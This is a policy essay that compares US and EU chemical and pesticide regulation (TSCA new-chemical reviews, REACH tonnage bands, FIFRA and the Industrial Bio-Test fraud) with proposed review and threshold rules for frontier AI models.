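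More than a decade later, EPA officials told GAO that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a harmful chemical. The joint study narrowly supports this for toxicity to fish but found the opposite for general health effects. A missed hazard was also hard to correct, because once production had started without any controls, the EPA had to use its powers over existing chemicals instead of those over new ones, which put a much heavier burden of proof on the government.

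An AI reviewer might want to use the same shortcut and infer what a new model can do from older models of similar size and training. That would probably work for most models, but its overall accuracy would be a poor measure of how well it worked for the dangerous ones. The reviewer would need to know how many of those the shortcut had identified.

### Five findings instead of silence

Since 2016 the EPA has had to make one of five findings on every notice. Suppose a company wants to make 50 tonnes a year of a new degreasing fluid. If good data show that the vapor damages the liver at the levels workers will breathe, the EPA finds that the fluid *presents an unreasonable risk*. It must then act against the risk, with a ban if necessary.

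Usually the data are not that good. Perhaps a similar chemical has damaged the livers of rats, but nobody has tested this one. The EPA can then find that the fluid *may present an unreasonable risk* and issue an order. The order might require respirators while the company runs a test, or it might keep the fluid off the market until the results are in. If there is no similar chemical, the EPA can find that it has *insufficient information* and issue the same kinds of order. It can also issue an order if it finds *substantial production or exposure*, because a lot of the fluid will reach people or the environment, even if it suspects no particular harm. If the EPA finds the fluid *not likely to present an unreasonable risk*, the company can go ahead without restrictions.

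Under the previous law, a lack of information justified an order only when combined with a possible risk or with large-scale production and exposure. A finding of insufficient information is now enough by itself to justify one, so a company that has done no tests can expect restrictions.

By 1 April 2025, the EPA had completed 2,267 cases under the new law:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
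| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Not allowed, at least until the company supplied more information | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

The EPA almost never refuses a new chemical outright, and a federal appeals court later vacated nine of its 23 refusals. But the low number of refusals understates how strict the system is. Some companies probably withdrew because they expected a bad answer, while others may have lost interest in the product, and the EPA's totals do not separate the two. The most common result is permission with conditions. Under the old law, the agency would have had to justify those conditions with evidence of possible risk or large-scale exposure.

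The results also depend heavily on who runs the agency. Among cases that reached a finding, the EPA allowed 77% without restrictions in fiscal 2019, under the first Trump administration, and 19% in fiscal 2023, under Biden. The mix of chemicals may have changed somewhat, but the statute was the same. This suggests that a phrase like "unreasonable risk" in an AI law would not settle which models could be released.

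Many new chemicals never go through the full process. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a *low-volume exemption*, which has a 30-day review. The EPA must still find that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and the exemption covers only the company that applied. This and several smaller exemptions account for more than half of annual applications. Between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA granted 1,966 exemptions and denied 358.

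An AI law could have a similar short review for limited releases, such as OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. Making less of a solvent reliably reduces the number of people it can hurt, but a single customer with a capable model could attack thousands of computers. A limit on the number of users would therefore also require checks on who they are.

The 2016 amendment reversed the default, so a company can no longer start production just because the agency missed its deadline. The burden of slow reviews used to fall on people exposed to chemicals the agency had not properly examined. It now falls on the companies waiting for an answer and on any customers who would have been better off with the new chemical than with the old one.

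### The queue

On 1 April 2025, the EPA had 427 notices pending. The newest figures come from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, which wants faster reviews. Its *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 new chemicals under review as of 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. (*The TSCA Backlog* also gives slightly lower totals of 446 under review and 409 past the deadline.) A few of the 416 may have been on an extension and so not yet late. A wait of more than a year exceeds any extension the law allows, though the company may have caused part of the delay.

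*Little's law*, a basic result in the study of queues, turns these counts into waiting times:

cases pending = arrival rate × average time.

If a café has ten people in it and 60 arrive each hour, the average customer stays for ten minutes. The EPA completed 216 notices in fiscal 2024, so with 427 pending the average time was about

427 ÷ 216 ≈ 2 years.

This calculation uses completions in place of arrivals, which is reasonable because the queue was roughly stable. The number pending stayed between 409 and 432 from November 2024 to April 2025. Using the 192 valid notices that arrived in fiscal 2024 instead gives 2.2 years.

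The EPA was not responsible for all of that time, because 136 of the 427 cases were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Applying the same formula to each group gives about 16 months with the agency and seven or eight months with the company. The average review would therefore have taken more than a year even if every company had replied immediately.

An agency with only enough staff to keep up with new filings cannot clear its backlog. If the EPA met its 90-day deadline, it would have only about 47 notices pending at any time. In fiscal 2024 it completed 24 more notices than it received. At that pace it would need about 16 years to cut the number pending from 427 to 47. Over the next six months it fell behind again, receiving 84 notices and completing 72.

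### Too strict a test, or too few people

Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026) reported that industry representatives and Republicans blamed the law at a Senate hearing in March 2026. They have a point, because the EPA must now make a finding even on a chemical that nobody is worried about, and missing information is both very common and a reason to impose restrictions. The American Chemistry Council says that producers commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants assuming the EPA will decide on time, and that they move research abroad when it does not.

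The number of notices also fell from 450 in fiscal 2017 to 202 in fiscal 2019, and has stayed near 200 since. The council attributes the drop to the amended law and uncertainty about review times. But the sharpest fall in the EPA's figures came in fiscal 2019, more than two years after the amendment, so something else may have contributed.

Democrats at the hearing blamed a lack of staff, which they said would hamper any reform. The EPA estimates that the amendment increased its workload about fivefold, since it went from making findings on a fifth of submissions to making them on all. That estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the drop in filings. If fiscal 2017 was typical of the years before, the increase was closer to twofold. Even that would be likely to create a backlog unless staffing also doubled.

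The best evidence for the staffing explanation comes from low-volume exemptions. In the spring of 2025 the EPA set up a dedicated team of risk assessors for 79 applications awaiting review. According to the EPA (2025), the agency went from 15 of these assessments a month to 53 without any change in the law. However, this was the agency's account of its own success, and it covered only two months. The agency also used existing resources, so it may have taken people away from other work. A year later, the queue of full notices was no shorter.

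Submissions with too little information also slow reviews. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the EPA completed 178 first assessments and 80 reworked ones, after companies sent new information or raised questions. Nearly a third of its assessments were repeats. Requiring the important tests at the start would prevent some of this rework, but companies would pay for more tests, including tests of chemicals that turned out to be harmless.

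The wording of the law alone can't explain the backlog, because under the same statute the EPA completed 402 notices in fiscal 2019 and 145 in fiscal 2023. Letting a chemical through is quicker than negotiating restrictions on it, so part of the difference came from how cautious the agency chose to be. Some groups think it is still not cautious enough, and in August 2026 two of them sued over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

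### The 2026 reform drafts

Republicans in both chambers drafted changes to the law in early 2026. The House draft, published in January, would speed up approvals and narrow the health and environmental concerns the EPA could raise. Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026) reported that the draft would also prioritize chemicals with evidence of health or safety benefits and those needed for national security or critical supply chains.

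The Senate draft followed in February and focused on new chemicals. It would extend by 20 years the EPA's authority to charge fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). ChemLinked's *U.S. Senate Committee Examines Discussion Draft for TSCA Fee Reauthorization* (2026) lists the draft's other main elements as clearer definitions of risk, tiered reviews and the use of outside assessors. Senator Kevin Cramer, who presided over the March hearing, called the changes "targeted reforms".

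Critics disputed that the changes in the Senate Republicans' draft were modest. Bob Sussman, a former senior EPA official who now advises environmental and health groups, said the draft would weaken the agency's independent reviews and create several new ways to avoid a full review, according to Inside TSCA's *Senate TSCA Draft Expands New Chemical Review Waivers, Sussman Says* (2026). *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill* (Borst, 2026) reported that environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined".

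Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) describes the change most relevant to AI, a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating toxic risks. If the EPA had to show that harm was more likely than not before restricting a new chemical, much of the pre-2016 problem would return, because the agency would again need evidence that companies had no duty to produce. The standard is also odd for serious harms. A one-in-five chance that a solvent causes cancer would fall well short of the threshold, but most people would still want the workers to have respirators.

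Neither draft became law. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached. Fees pay for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026), and the authority to charge them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a spending law that extended that authority to 11 December.

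Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought Congress might renew the fees before then but would probably not rewrite the rest of the law. In early December, the EPA still had to make a finding on every new chemical, and its authority to charge for that work was due to expire in about a week.

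### The staff and the default rule an AI reviewer would need

Suppose ten AI developers each release four new frontier models a year, and all 40 need review. If each review takes 90 days, Little's law gives about ten models under review at any time. If each takes two years, as a new chemical's review does, there are 80 under review, eight from each developer. A model that would have stayed competitive for six months would be approved a year and a half after that period ended.

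These figures depend heavily on what counts as a new model. If each model also had five updates a year that needed their own review, the office would receive 240 notices a year, more than the EPA receives for new chemicals. At any one time, it would have about 59 under review if each review took 90 days, or 480 if each took two years.

In the easier case of 40 models a year and 90-day reviews, suppose that each review occupies six people full time. If releases were spread evenly over the year, 60 reviewers would be enough, but competing developers tend to release models close together. Even if releases came at random, more than 15 models would be under review about one day in twenty. Reviewing 15 at once would take about 90 people, and S.5616 allowed for 50 special hires. Congress would have to accept that some reviewers would have little to do in quiet months, because an office that is always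 fully busy cannot clear a backlog. The office's funding should also not depend on a fee authority that Congress renews for ten weeks at a time.

Even a well-staffed office will miss some deadlines, so a review system needs a default rule for when that happens. Automatic approval and automatic refusal both work badly when the office is overworked. A compromise could follow the EPA's most common decision, which is to allow a chemical under restrictions. Once the deadline had passed, a developer could release its model under standard restrictions that required it to keep the weights on its own servers, check who its customers were and watch for misuse. An open-weight release would still need explicit approval.

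This would work only if the review period started once the developer had filed all the required tests. Otherwise a developer could file too little and wait out the period. The regulator would also need the power, which the EPA gained in 2016, to restrict a product because too little is known about it. Even then, a model that is very good at breaking into computers could sometimes reach customers before the government had finished reviewing it. The regulator should therefore review the models with the most worrying test results first, even though developers of ordinary models would wait longer.

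## European chemicals registration: thresholds by tonnage, and no sale without data

Unlike TSCA, REACH requires a minimum set of data before a chemical goes on sale, and it requires more data at higher tonnages. This should spare small producers most of the cost while ensuring that somebody has tested the chemicals Europe uses most. The EU AI Act and the American frontier bills also base duties on size, but they measure it in training compute and money.

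### What each band adds

A company that enters a higher tonnage band adds that band's tests to those it already owes, according to REACH Online's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*. The main additions are:

| Tonnes a year | Main tests added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; gene damage in bacteria; poisoning from a single dose; toxicity to water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
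| 10 to 100 | Gene damage in mammalian cells; a 28-day repeated-dose study; a first screen for harm to reproduction; short-term toxicity to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day repeated-dose study; harm to unborn offspring; long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas; build-up in living tissue |
| Over 1,000 | A full reproduction study; harm to unborn offspring in a second species; more long-term environmental tests; sometimes a cancer study |

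A company that invents a cleaning solvent and makes 5 tonnes of it a year needs the tests in the first row. It must also submit any other relevant results it has, according to *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company files its registration, pays a fee and may start selling three weeks later unless ECHA objects. For substances that were on the market before REACH, REACH Online's *Annex VII* requires only physical and chemical data in the lowest band, not toxicity tests, unless the substances meet criteria that mark them as likely hazards.

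When production reaches 10 tonnes, the company must provide the tests in the second row and a *chemical safety report*, which assesses how people and the environment will come into contact with the solvent and how to control the risk. It can order these tests without asking ECHA. From 100 tonnes, it must send ECHA a proposal for each new test in the two highest bands and wait for a decision before starting, as the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *The Registration Process* explains. This step exists mainly to prevent unnecessary animal experiments.

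The company can keep selling the solvent while ECHA considers the proposal and the laboratory runs the study. So for the longest and most expensive tests, the company can satisfy "no data, no market" with a plan for getting the data. Growing from 100 to 500 tonnes requires no further tests, and the next set applies at 1,000 tonnes.

These rules rely on companies to notice when they cross a tonnage threshold and to update their registrations. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, cites a 2019 finding that 55% of companies had no system for updating their registrations and 18% were violating the duty to update them.

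### Who pays for the tests

The companies pay, and those that register the same substance normally have to file their test data together. A newcomer must first ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance. Through this inquiry, the newcomer gains access to the earlier company's information, according to HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. Since REACH forbids repeating a test on vertebrate animals when results exist, the newcomer has to buy a share in those results.

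If four companies each make more than 100 tonnes of a substance and split a €600,000 set of studies equally, each pays €150,000. If a fifth joins on equal terms, each share falls to €120,000 and the first four get €30,000 back each. A company making 5 tonnes pays nothing towards these studies, because companies share only the cost of the data required for their own tonnage band.

A company can file separately on certain grounds, for instance if joining would cost it far too much or reveal trade secrets. In 2025 ECHA inspected 13 registration dossiers from companies that had left a joint filing. Almost all were non-compliant, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some companies leave to avoid paying for data.

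AI developers rarely sell the same frontier model, so they would have fewer test results to share than chemical companies do. But many companies build products on the same open-weight model. They could split the cost of testing it, and each could then pay to test its own changes. The regulator would have to decide when a changed model still counts as the same one, which is already difficult with chemicals.

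### How good the data are

ECHA checks that each new registration is complete, but Article 20 of REACH excludes the quality of the data from that check. A company can therefore begin selling a chemical before ECHA has assessed its data. ECHA examines data quality later, and only for some dossiers.

Most dossiers have failed these later checks. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked more than 1,000 dossiers and found 69% non-compliant, according to *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, a collection of workshop papers from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). In 2016 it made 183 checks and sent 168 requests for missing information (Citeline, *ECHA Report*, 2017). In 2018 it wanted more information in 211 of 286 cases, or 74%, the Food Packaging Forum reported. However, ECHA mostly picks dossiers it has some reason to worry about, so these figures probably overstate the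 failure rate among all dossiers.

The German institute's own audits covered far more files. The first, *REACH Compliance*, published by the German environment ministry (BMUV), evaluated 1,814 dossiers and found deficiencies in 58% at an initial screening. Most of the deficient dossiers had problems with one or two kinds of data. Often the company had tested a material that did not match the substance it was registering, or had not used the appropriate test method.

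The screening covered dossiers for chemicals made in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes, which should have had the best data. It left many entries undecided because the company had offered a substitute for a standard test or a reason to skip it. A second *REACH Compliance* report (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) re-examined those entries and found that between 12% and 61%, depending on the type of effect, lacked essential information or needed correcting.

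The best estimate for ordinary dossiers comes from the third audit, because it used a random sample. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers for chemicals made in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes, then examined 500 of them more closely. They looked at eight kinds of data, such as repeated-dose toxicity and biodegradation. On average, 45% of entries met the requirements, 24% did not, and the auditors could not decide about the other 31%. Entries on toxicity to water life failed most often, at 46%, so at least 46% of the dossiers broke the rules somewhere.

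The audit mostly checked whether a substitute met the formal rules rather than whether its science was good, so some entries that passed may rest on weak science. Some undecided entries may be good. For reproductive harm, 76% of entries stayed undecided, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 9% to 85%.

Companies also did less testing than the slogan suggests. In the screening of all 2,053 dossiers, only 12% of entries contained an accepted standard test on the registered substance, and 57% relied on a substitute or a waiver. The most common substitute was *read-across*, the use of test results from a similar chemical, much as the EPA does when it has no data. The auditors accepted 61% of read-across cases.

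Over five years, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information to fill gaps in the data, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*. But ECHA's five-year report, published in 2026, still listed poor data and late updates among the main problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

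REACH still seems to have produced far more information than the American system. But ECHA receives about 3,800 initial registrations a year, so reading each one closely before sale would take an enormous staff. An AI regulator reviewing 40 frontier models a year could read every file before release. It should do so because developers, like chemical companies, will be tempted to submit files that only look complete.

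### A revision that did not happen

The European Commission announced an overhaul of REACH in 2020 and then postponed it several times. The Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

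Roswall said it was the wrong time to revise the rules, with European chemical companies struggling with high energy costs and Asian competition (The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*). Critics blamed lobbying. The Food Packaging Forum reported that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, and 14 with civil society. The Commission now says it will concentrate on enforcement, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026).

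The European Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes without a new law. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, thinks a possible allowance for people's exposure to many chemicals at once is worth watching, since REACH mainly assesses each substance alone. But she thinks larger reforms, such as registering polymers, are no longer under consideration. The tonnage bands will therefore probably stay the same for some time, which is a reason to choose the thresholds in an AI statute carefully.

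### Why tonnes, and where they fail

Tonnage is easy to measure because a company knows how much it makes, and an inspector can check the company's figure against invoices and customs records. Tonnage also roughly tracks exposure, since a chemical made in large amounts usually reaches more workers, rivers and homes.

Tonnage does not measure toxicity, though. Suppose a company makes 500 kilograms a year of a chemical that harms people at a dose of 0.1 milligrams. That is five billion harmful doses, but the company does not have to register because it makes less than one tonne. Another company makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a chemical that is harmful at 10 grams. That is 500 million harmful doses, a tenth as many, but this company must provide data from every test in the table.

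Tonnage is also an imperfect measure of exposure. The thresholds apply to each company separately, so ten companies could make 900 kilograms each, nine tonnes in all, without any of them having to register. And 500 tonnes of a chemical that never leaves a sealed reactor may reach fewer people than 5 tonnes sold in spray cans.

REACH partly addresses these problems. Old low-volume chemicals that look hazardous lose their exemption from toxicity tests, and chemicals that stay inside a controlled process need less data. Regulators can also restrict a dangerous substance at any tonnage, but they have to know about it first.

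### Training compute as a threshold

The compute threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in S.5616 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER then adds duties in steps, as REACH does. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers, with the money counted over the preceding 36 months and across affiliated companies:

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Main duties added |
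|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Keep an outside verifier with continuing access |

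The upper tiers are based on what a developer can afford, not on hazard or exposure. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, spent most of it on an enormous model and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier because its revenue was under $50 million. REACH is stricter because it gives small companies a discount on the registration fee but requires the same data from them.

Compute also differs from tonnage in being a proxy for hazard rather than exposure. REACH uses tonnage to decide how much a company must find out about a chemical's hazard, which is not yet known. A compute threshold is a forecast of the results of the very tests it is meant to trigger. If the forecast is too low, nobody has to run the tests, and the mistake may go unnoticed. A chemical below the tonnage threshold may be very toxic, but there is at least not much of it, whereas a model below the compute threshold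 could have a hundred million users.

The 2024 paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes the related criticism that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It still describes compute as a particularly attractive threshold because capability tends to rise with compute. A capability test would be more direct, but it can't be run until the model exists.

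### How well compute predicts capability

By early 2025 there was already good evidence that a model could be very capable and fall below both thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's weights for each one. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason through problems step by step. It released the result, R1, as an open-weight model in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the AIME, on which OpenAI's o1 had scored 79.2%. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3. Those figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, but a company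 copying the method would not have to pay for those either.

*Distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one, takes even less computation. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) trained an open-weight model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Under FRONTIER, a model's total includes its original training run and any later substantial modification, but apparently not the computation that went into the stronger "teacher" model.

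More computation at run time can also improve a model's results without changing its weights. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their model reason for longer, its score on the AIME rose from 50% to 57%, which was only two more correct answers out of 30. Stronger evidence came in December 2024, when the score of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles rose from 76% to 88% with 172 times as much computation. A threshold based on training computation does not count computation at run time. A customer who pays for more computation than the developer used in testing may therefore find abilities that the developer never saw.

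More compute does not always produce a better model, even among the largest developers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the main run.

Mathematics scores indicate danger only indirectly, so a biology model is a closer case. The largest version of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, took only about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. In 2025 researchers used the Evo models to help design complete viruses, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but a general compute threshold would have missed the model even if they had included them.

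President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This resembles REACH's stricter treatment of small-volume chemicals that look hazardous. Adding a lower threshold for models that look dangerous is probably the easiest way to fix a compute threshold, but it only works for dangers that legislators have anticipated.

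Thresholds also age. A 2024 analysis led by researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in

8 × log₂10 ≈ 27 months,

and a model with the abilities that once took 10^26 operations would then need only 10^25. The rate is disputed. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain appears only in large models and that progress for small ones has been much slower. If they are right, the threshold would age more slowly.

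The Commission can adjust its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. FRONTIER would let its new Under Secretary of Commerce increase the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. A power only to increase them would make sense if the worry is that cheaper compute will bring too many harmless models under the law, but it would not help with dangerous models that fall below the thresholds because they need less compute every year.

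An early version of California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by also covering any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations* describes how legislators narrowed the bill by replacing that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

A compute threshold is still useful. The first model to reach a new level of ability usually comes from a developer with a very large budget, so the threshold has a good chance of covering it. Cheap imitations come later, and reviewing the first model could give the government some months to prepare for them, if it also has a way to regulate them.

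### What an exposure threshold would count

The simplest count is the number of users. Under the EU AI Act, this is already one of seven criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. A user threshold suits harms that add up across many people, such as bad medical advice, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a homemade pathogen, because a single determined user could make one.

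A regulator could also count *agents*, meaning copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own. A customer who runs a thousand agents is still one user, but those agents could probe a thousand computer networks at the same time. Counting agents would also cover an unreleased model that its developer uses heavily internally.

The third measure is access. A model that only answers questions can do less direct damage than one that sends email and runs code, and both can do less than one that operates a power station. Access has no unit like tonnes, so the law would need a list of permissions, and the most sensitive permission a model has would determine which duties apply. Ten copies of a model that controls the electricity grid might belong in a higher band than ten million copies of a chatbot.

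All three measures fail for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see who runs the model or what they connect it to. The safest rule would treat such a model as having the highest exposure from its first day. That would be expensive for developers of modest open-weight models, so a short hazard test should come first, and models that can do little harm should be exempt.

### Keeping the steps and changing the measure

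The stepped thresholds carry over to AI better than either tonnage or compute does as a measure. Whatever they measure, steps let a law cover small developers without requiring a full safety case from each, and they avoid a single threshold at which a company goes from no duties to all of them. An AI law could use compute to decide which models need hazard tests before release, because no other measure is available that early, and add cheap screening tests for smaller models. The developer's further duties could then depend on the model's users, agents and access.

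But the timing would have to change. A solvent usually takes years to grow from 5 to 500 tonnes, and REACH lets the company sell it while the 90-day study is still running. An AI product can reach a hundred million users in about two months, as ChatGPT reportedly did, so tests that begin when the developer crosses a threshold would finish too late. The developer should have to complete the next band's tests before entering that band, and cap the number of users or agents until it has. Some developers would have to turn customers away from a safe model while they waited for the results.

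## Pesticide registration: prescribed tests, faked results and repeated review

Under REACH, a company can sell a chemical before any official has judged its data. In the United States, a new pesticide normally can't be sold until the EPA has read the company's studies and registered the product. FIFRA, the law that requires this review, is the American chemical law closest to full approval, and so a useful guide to what the MONITOR Act might involve. Requiring tests helps only if the tests are sound, and in the 1970s the EPA was relying on hundreds that turned out to be worthless.

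### What the applicant has to show

A company that wants to register a pesticide must submit studies that meet the EPA's requirements, or cite suitable ones, according to the agency's guidance on pesticide data. For a pesticide used on food, the required tests range from single-dose poisoning tests to feeding studies that last most of a rat's life, with further tests on birds, fish and bees. The EPA publishes guidelines for running the tests, which leaves the company less room to design easy ones. According to GAO's *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013), a decision takes between 3 and 24 months.

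The insecticide can be registered even if it does some harm. FIFRA forbids "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which include harm to people, and the EPA must take economic, social and environmental costs and benefits into account. It can therefore accept the death of some fish if the apple crop is much better. Residues on food must meet a stricter test, a "reasonable certainty" that they will do no harm, and the EPA can give very little weight there to the benefit to farmers.

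Registration covers only the uses on the label, which sets the crops, doses and precautions. A farmer who ignores the label breaks federal law. For the most dangerous products, the EPA can limit use to trained and certified applicators. AI developers publish usage policies, but a customer who breaks one usually risks only losing the account. A legally binding label would be hard to write for a general-purpose model because it has too many uses to list. Restricting use to certified people would be easier to copy. For example, a developer could give vetted biologists a version of its model that answers questions the standard version refuses.

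The European Union's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, bars some substances on hazard alone, without an estimate of how much harm they would cause at the doses people would encounter. Regulators refuse any pesticide ingredient that is a known or presumed human carcinogen unless exposure would be negligible, for instance because the product stays in a closed system. A narrow exception covers serious threats to crops that farmers cannot control any other way.

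The EU and the United States have made very different decisions about chlorothalonil, a fungicide. The EU refused to renew its approval in 2019, partly because the EU's food safety agency thought it should be classed as a presumed carcinogen. In the United States, the EPA recently issued an interim decision updating the safety measures for the fungicide, according to Prero, Culleen and colleagues in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*.

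The European approach spares regulators a difficult estimate of exposure, but it can also remove a product that farmers could have used safely.

### Industrial Bio-Test

Few pesticide companies had the staff to run every test themselves, so many hired Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). Joseph Calandra, a Northwestern University professor, had founded IBT near Chicago in 1953. When the government tightened its data requirements around 1970, IBT took on more work than it could do. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies. At its height, it ran 35% to 40% of the tests done in private American laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (2023).

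In *Faking It* (1983), the journalist Keith Schneider used grand jury testimony to describe conditions inside the laboratory. In one animal room, which the staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system sprayed the cages with cold mist and covered the floor with four inches of water. Mice drowned in their feeding troughs. During a two-year study of more than 200 animals, 80% of the animals in the room died. Many bodies rotted before anyone could examine them, and technicians recorded these as TBD/TDA, for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal". Elsewhere, escaped rodents bred with wild ones, and staff hunted them with squeeze bottles of chloroform. The fumes from one hunt killed about 50 caged mice in an experiment, a technician testified, and the experiment continued.

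Two of the faked studies tested Sencor, a weedkiller, and Nemacur, which kills soil worms. Their maker, Chemagro, had ordered 18-month cancer studies in mice. So many mice died early that an IBT manager ordered 1,000 replacements and told a technician to keep them out of the records. IBT then killed the mice after 14 months without telling Chemagro, and the final report showed almost no early deaths.

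The study also needed a group of mice fed a known carcinogen, to show that these mice could develop cancer. Too few mice in that group survived to show this. According to the testimony, IBT took results from a different study, in which technicians had painted the carcinogen on the animals' skin, and converted them to an equivalent dose in food.

Canadian officials became suspicious and asked for the full list of deaths. A technician named Philip Smith then spent most of his time for four or five months making up individual records to match the false totals. The Canadians accepted them, and so did the EPA, which registered both pesticides in 1976. This is probably the most worrying part for anyone designing a review system, because the regulators made a sensible request and received complete, consistent records that were invented.

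IBT also deceived some of its clients. Chemagro did not learn about the shortened studies until 1977. A toxicologist at the drug company Syntex complained that regulators would reject IBT's report on Syntex's arthritis drug, Naprosyn, but he apparently did not know that IBT had invented some of the blood and urine results.

Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer, was in a different position. Paul Wright left Monsanto for IBT, ran its rat toxicology section for about 18 months, and then returned to Monsanto as toxicology manager. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft that described one of its industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". At Monsanto's request, as Rosner and Markowitz show from company documents, it changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". (Both historians have been expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over these chemicals, but the study appeared in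 a peer-reviewed journal and the documents are the company's own.)

### How the fraud came out

Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, found the fraud in 1976. Senate hearings had recently exposed false research in the drug industry, and he had begun checking studies at random. One was the Naprosyn study, in which no rats had developed cancer, although some laboratory rats always do over two years. Gross went to IBT to see the raw data and found that rats listed as dead in one part of the study were listed as alive in another.

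After his first visit, IBT shredded much of its raw data, according to federal investigators. The FDA had no power to subpoena the rest, so it passed the case to the Justice Department, which eventually seized 30,000 documents. A grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two others in 1981. The trial lasted six months and filled more than 17,000 pages of transcript, Judge Cudahy noted on appeal. On 21 October 1983 the court found three former IBT officials, including Wright but not Calandra, guilty of mail fraud and making false statements to the government, according to the EPA (1983).

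Besides the two pesticide ingredients in the indictment, IBT had tested about 200 others, including atrazine and paraquat, according to Hoffman's *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* (1981). The EPA eventually judged 801 of IBT's tests invalid. These covered 140 chemicals still on sale, and in July 1983, seven years after Gross's first visit, the makers of 34 of them had 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so, as The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* reported.

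The review took so long partly because the EPA at first did the companies' work for them. It checked IBT's reports against the surviving raw data, then searched each chemical's whole file for other studies that might fill the gaps. In April 1982, according to what appears to be the EPA's own summary of the program, the agency began to presume that an IBT study was invalid if the company had chosen not to audit it. The company would have to replace the study unless it could persuade the agency otherwise.

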